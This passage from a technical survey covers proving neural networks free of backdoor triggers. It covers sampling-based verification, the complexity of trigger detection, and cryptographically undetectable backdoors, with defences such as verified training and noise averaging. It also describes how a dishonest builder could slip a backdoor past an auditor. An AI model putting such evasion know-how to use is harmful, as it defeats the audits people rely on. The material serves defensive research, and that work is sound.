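Pham and Sun ran the full method on six MNIST networks with three or five hidden layers of 10 or 50 neurons each. With θ = 0.9 and K = 5, they verified three networks for all ten target labels and a fourth for nine. Each of these four took between half an hour and eight hours. The other two used the tanh activation function, which DeepPoly approximates less precisely.

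They also ran a single round with the first 100 test images on 51 networks trained on clean data, including convolutional ones and one with 1,024 neurons per layer. The round was clean for 455 of the 510 pairs of network and target label. These 455 proofs rule out little except triggers that never fail. A trigger with a 90% success rate would work on all 100 images less than once in 10,000 tries, so the round would almost certainly be clean even if such a trigger existed. Even a trigger with a 99% success rate would miss at least one image more often than not.

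The search for triggers was tested on 45 networks trained on data in which 20% of the images had a white 3 by 3 square in one corner. The optimizer found the exact white square in 33 of them, in 50 seconds on average. In the other 12, the backdoor had not worked properly, because either the network gave the target label to every image or the square worked on less than 80% of them. The test favoured the search, which used only images on which the planted square was known to work.

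One of the clean tanh networks had patches that worked more than 80% of the time for two of the labels. Nobody had planted them, so they are natural triggers like those Tao and colleagues found.

### What the builder can still choose

The proof covers only triggers of one shape that put the same pixel values in the same position on every image. The auditor doesn't need to know the position, because the verifier checks every position, but does need a limit on the trigger's size. A large enough square covers smaller triggers of any shape, but it leaves more pixels free to vary, so the verifier is more likely to end without an answer.

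A builder can also make the trigger work only on some images. Pham and Sun discuss a backdoor that makes a face recognition system identify Bob as Alice, the manager, but has no effect on other people's faces. Its success rate over all faces is tiny, so it would easily pass the auditor's test. The auditor can catch it by sampling only photographs of Bob, but must then test every pair of original and target labels, which means 90 pairs for ten digits and 999,000 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. An attacker who can try several times may also accept a trigger whose success rate is below the auditor's threshold.

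Triggers that blend a picture into the image are manageable if the auditor knows the blending strength. Reflections are much harder, because the verifier would need to know where the reflection falls in each image. Pham and Sun leave out triggers that can differ freely from one image to the next. Proving that no such trigger exists would include proving local robustness, since an adversarial change is a trigger made for a single image. The specification also excludes objects in the scene, such as the potted plant.

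As in any audit of an untrusted builder, the auditor has to use images the builder did not know in advance. Otherwise, the builder could train the network to ignore the trigger on those images.

Within these limits, the proof rules out backdoors regardless of how the builder might have planted them, whether by poisoning the training data or by editing the weights by hand. This is an advantage over most backdoor detectors, which look for signs that a typical backdoor leaves behind. Making the network hard to analyse doesn't help the builder, because the verifier then returns no proof and the auditor can reject the network.

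### Using an ordinary verifier

In *VPN*, Sun, Usman and colleagues (2022) use existing verifiers to check a similar property, namely whether some patch sends all but at most k images in a finite test set to one label. Such a patch must work on at least one of any k + 1 images in the set, so the search needs to start from only k + 1 of them.

For each starting image, patch position and label, the verifier searches for pixel values that make the network output that label. The algorithm then tests those values on the rest of the test set. If they fail to produce the label on too many images, the algorithm excludes that exact combination of values and runs the verifier again. If k + 1 starting images yield no trigger, the algorithm reports that the network is not poisoned.

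Forbidding one combination at a time hardly reduces an infinite set of possible values, so a search can easily reach its time limit (30 minutes in the experiments). The published algorithm treats a timeout as if the search had proved that there is no trigger. Its verdict is therefore a proof only if no search timed out, and an auditor who doesn't trust the network's builder would have to count timeouts as failures.

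The digit experiments used networks that had triggers. With 16 test images and k = 15, the algorithm stopped as soon as a patch worked on a single image. Even so, the patches it found in two small poisoned networks worked on 95% to 97% of test images. They also worked on 40% to 81% of images when Sun and colleagues tried them on two larger convolutional networks trained on data with the same planted trigger.

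They suggest using this transfer to look for backdoors in networks that are too large to verify. The auditor would train a small network on the same data, search it for triggers, and test those triggers on the large network. This can work if the backdoor came from the data. But a dishonest builder who edits the weights directly can hand over clean data, and the small network will then have no backdoor to find.

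### Why triggers are harder than counterexamples

Proving that a network has no trigger is also hard in theory. A single altered input can refute a claim of local robustness, and anyone can check it by running the network. Computer scientists call a problem co-NP if every "no" answer has a short proof of this kind. Confirming that a patch is a trigger requires showing that it works on all inputs, which is itself a co-NP problem.

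Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, proves that deciding whether a ReLU network has a trigger is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which means it is one of the hardest problems in the class Σ₂ᵖ. This class consists of problems of deciding whether some choice works against every possible reply. The table compares detecting triggers with checking other properties an auditor might want.

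| Property | Form | Complexity for ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs stay in an allowed set throughout a region | for all inputs | co-NP-complete |
| Raising one input never lowers the score | for all pairs of inputs | co-NP-complete |
| A given field never affects the output | for all pairs of inputs | co-NP-complete |
| A trigger exists | there is a patch, for all inputs | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Every input is close to a change of label | for all inputs, there is a change | at most one level above co-NP, exact difficulty unknown |

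In the worst case, the bank's rules about ratings and unused fields are no harder to check than local robustness, but checking for triggers is one level harder.

An auditor probably cannot detect triggers in every network by making a polynomial number of queries to a robustness verifier, even a perfect one. If that many queries were always enough, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to a low level. The hierarchy is a series of complexity classes that computer scientists believe get harder at every level, and very few of them expect it to collapse. This is a worst-case result, and the networks that auditors actually meet could be easier to check.

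Sampling avoids the extra level. Pham and Sun fix K images, which replaces "for all inputs" with K conditions, so the solver only has to decide whether a single patch meets all of them. The conclusion is weaker because it covers only most images from the data and has a margin of error.

Wurm's proof requires the patch's pixel values to come from a finite list, as they do in an image file. Nobody knows whether the problem is equally hard when the values can be any real numbers, and whether a trigger exists can depend on which values are allowed. Suppose a network gives the target label only when one patch pixel is between 0.25 and 0.625. If the pixel can be only black (0) or white (1), the network has no trigger, but a search over all real values will find one, such as 0.5. Wurm suggests that this might be one reason detectors that search over continuous values sometimes report triggers that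 nobody planted. A proof that no trigger exists among the real values is still valid for image files, because it covers every value a file can store.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Three cryptographic theorems show that, for certain kinds of network, a builder can produce hard cases on purpose, which a worst-case result alone does not establish. The theorems differ in their assumptions and in what the auditor sees.

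| Result | Networks | Auditor sees | Hidden from | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, any classifier | any | inputs and outputs only | efficient tests | one-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | one hidden layer | weights and training data | efficient tests | certain lattice or statistical problems are hard |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | deep, with a fixed random first layer | all weights | every test, apart from a small advantage | none for hiding, hard lattice problems for exclusive use |

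A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on them. Lattice problems concern regular grids of points in many dimensions, and several new encryption standards rely on these problems being hard to solve.

In both results by Goldwasser and colleagues, a person with a secret key can flip the label of any input by changing the input slightly. For the version that works with any classifier, they prove that nobody without the key can efficiently find even one input on which the altered network and the original differ. This holds even for someone who reads the weights, although the theorem does not rule out that such a reader could notice that something has been added. For the networks with random features, the weights look like those of an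 honestly trained network, but anyone who sees a single triggered input next to its original can trigger that backdoor on any other input.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the idea to deep networks and to auditors with unlimited computing power. The result requires that the first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses n input numbers into m, that the later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much, and that the inputs are whole numbers from a limited range. Under these conditions, no test can tell honest and backdoored networks apart with an advantage of more than roughly √(m/n).

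Instead of flipping labels, this key gives the builder, for any input, a very different input that produces almost the same output. This could cause a false match in a system that compares people or documents by the network's outputs. A local robustness certificate doesn't protect against this, because it only covers small changes to an input.

Honest networks of this kind also contain such pairs of inputs, but under the lattice assumption, nobody can find them efficiently without a key. The builder's advantage therefore comes mostly from knowing the key, and very little of it is visible in the network.

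The bound is meaningful only if the first layer compresses its input strongly. In a demonstration on pictures of clothing, Bogdanov and colleagues compressed 784 numbers into 256. This makes √(m/n) about 0.57, at which the theorem guarantees little, and they leave a precise estimate for future work. In a separate test on single random layers with 100 inputs, using the key was about a billion times better at producing near-identical outputs than the methods they tried without it.

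### Do undetectable backdoors block certification?

Goldwasser and colleagues call their results a significant theoretical roadblock to certifying robustness. A perfect training method would produce networks with no adversarial examples. If a builder can plant an undetectable backdoor in such a network, the backdoored version has an adversarial example for every input, yet no efficient test can tell it from the original. It seems to follow that nobody could ever certify the original as robust.

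Suppose an efficient, sound verifier certifies a fraction *a* of inputs on honest networks at radius ε, and the backdoor can flip the label of any input with a change no larger than ε. The verifier can't certify any input on the backdoored network, because there is always an input within ε that gets a different label. An auditor can therefore distinguish the two networks with advantage *a* by checking whether the verifier certifies a random input. If the backdoor is undetectable, *a* must be close to zero.

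Therefore, for any undetectable backdoor of this kind, either efficient verifiers also fail on honest networks of the same type, or the trigger is larger than ε and lies outside the specification. The theorems limit only how often a verifier can succeed, so in both cases any certificate the auditor obtains is still true.

The roadblock still applies to some networks. An honest builder who uses one of the affected training methods may have a robust network but no efficient way to prove that it is robust. The theorems only cover efficient tests, so they don't rule out a slow verifier, but exact verification of a large network could take too long to be practical.

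Successful certification can also rule out some backdoors. Hu and colleagues certified most CIFAR-10 test images at an L2 radius of 36/255, running the network once per image. For their training method, an undetectable backdoor that works on every image with a change no larger than that radius is therefore impossible, because it would reduce the certified share to zero. A backdoor that works on only 1% of images could still go undetected, because it would lower the share by at most one percentage point.

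In the lattice-based construction by Goldwasser and colleagues, honest networks seem to fail certification too. Bogdanov and colleagues report that someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples in the backdoored networks than the backdoor provides. If this attack didn't also work on the honest networks, it would be an efficient test for the backdoor, which the theorem rules out. The honest networks must therefore also have adversarial perturbations no larger than the trigger, so no sound verifier could certify them as robust to perturbations of that size.

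In practice, the sign of the backdoor that works with any classifier would be a verifier that times out. The verifier can't certify an input that has a trigger inside the perturbation set, and it can't efficiently find the trigger as a counterexample. Certified accuracy counts timeouts as failures, but an auditor who treats them as harmless would miss this kind of backdoor.

### Protection without detection

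It may still be possible to prevent or disable a backdoor that an auditor can't detect, but further training on clean data is not guaranteed to work. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a builder can turn any network into one of similar size that gives the same outputs but does not change under further gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting weights during training.

Controlling the random choices is more promising. If the auditor supplies the random numbers for training, the builder cannot tamper with them, and the white-box backdoors in the table tamper with nothing else. Several servers could also generate the numbers jointly, which is safe as long as at least one is honest. For the deep networks that Bogdanov and colleagues study, the auditor could draw the random first layer and give it to the builder.

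The auditor must also know that the builder used those numbers and ran the agreed training method. In verified training, the builder supplies a cryptographic proof that a particular computation produced the network. Goldwasser and colleagues say that producing this proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. Verified training also requires an agreed method. A bank that only wants to rent computing power can specify the data and the algorithm in advance, but a bank that pays a firm for its expertise expects the firm to choose them. If the firm supplies poisoned data, the proof shows only that the firm ran the training correctly on that data, and the network can still contain a backdoor.

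A third protection is to add noise when the network is in use, as in randomized smoothing, but to average the outputs instead of taking the most common label. Suppose the outputs lie between −1 and 1 and the noise in each input number has a standard deviation of σ. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the averaged network h̃ satisfies

$$|\tilde h(x) - \tilde h(y)| \le \frac{e\sqrt{2}}{\sigma}\,\|x-y\|_2,$$

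whatever network the builder supplied. The auditor therefore gets a limit on slope without the builder's cooperation. To estimate the average to within 0.1 with 99% confidence, their formula requires about 1,060 runs of the network per input.

Averaging can make the answers less accurate. The theorem limits this loss only if the correct answer changes slowly as the input changes and the inputs are spread evenly over some region. The auditor doesn't have to assume these conditions hold, because the limit on slope doesn't depend on them and the auditor can measure the averaged network's accuracy on fresh labelled data.

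The guarantee can require noise whose standard deviation, σ, exceeds the full range of a pixel from black to white. For example, the formula requires a σ of about 1.5 to keep a trigger with an L2 size of 0.1 from moving the output by more than a quarter. This bound is a worst case, and randomized smoothing often does better on real networks. But the auditor still needs to know roughly how large the trigger is, and a builder who knows σ can choose a trigger larger than the guarantee covers.

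The loan classifiers show both outcomes. With σ = 1, the network with the tent refuses only about 12% of the noisy copies of an applicant rated 8, so the averaged answer is correctly to approve. The same noise does not remove the trigger in the unused field. If an applicant rated 2 enters z = 9, the network approves more than 99.99% of the noisy copies. To average that trigger away, the bank would need noise about as large as the change from 0 to 9, which on a ten-point scale would also obscure honest applicants' ratings.
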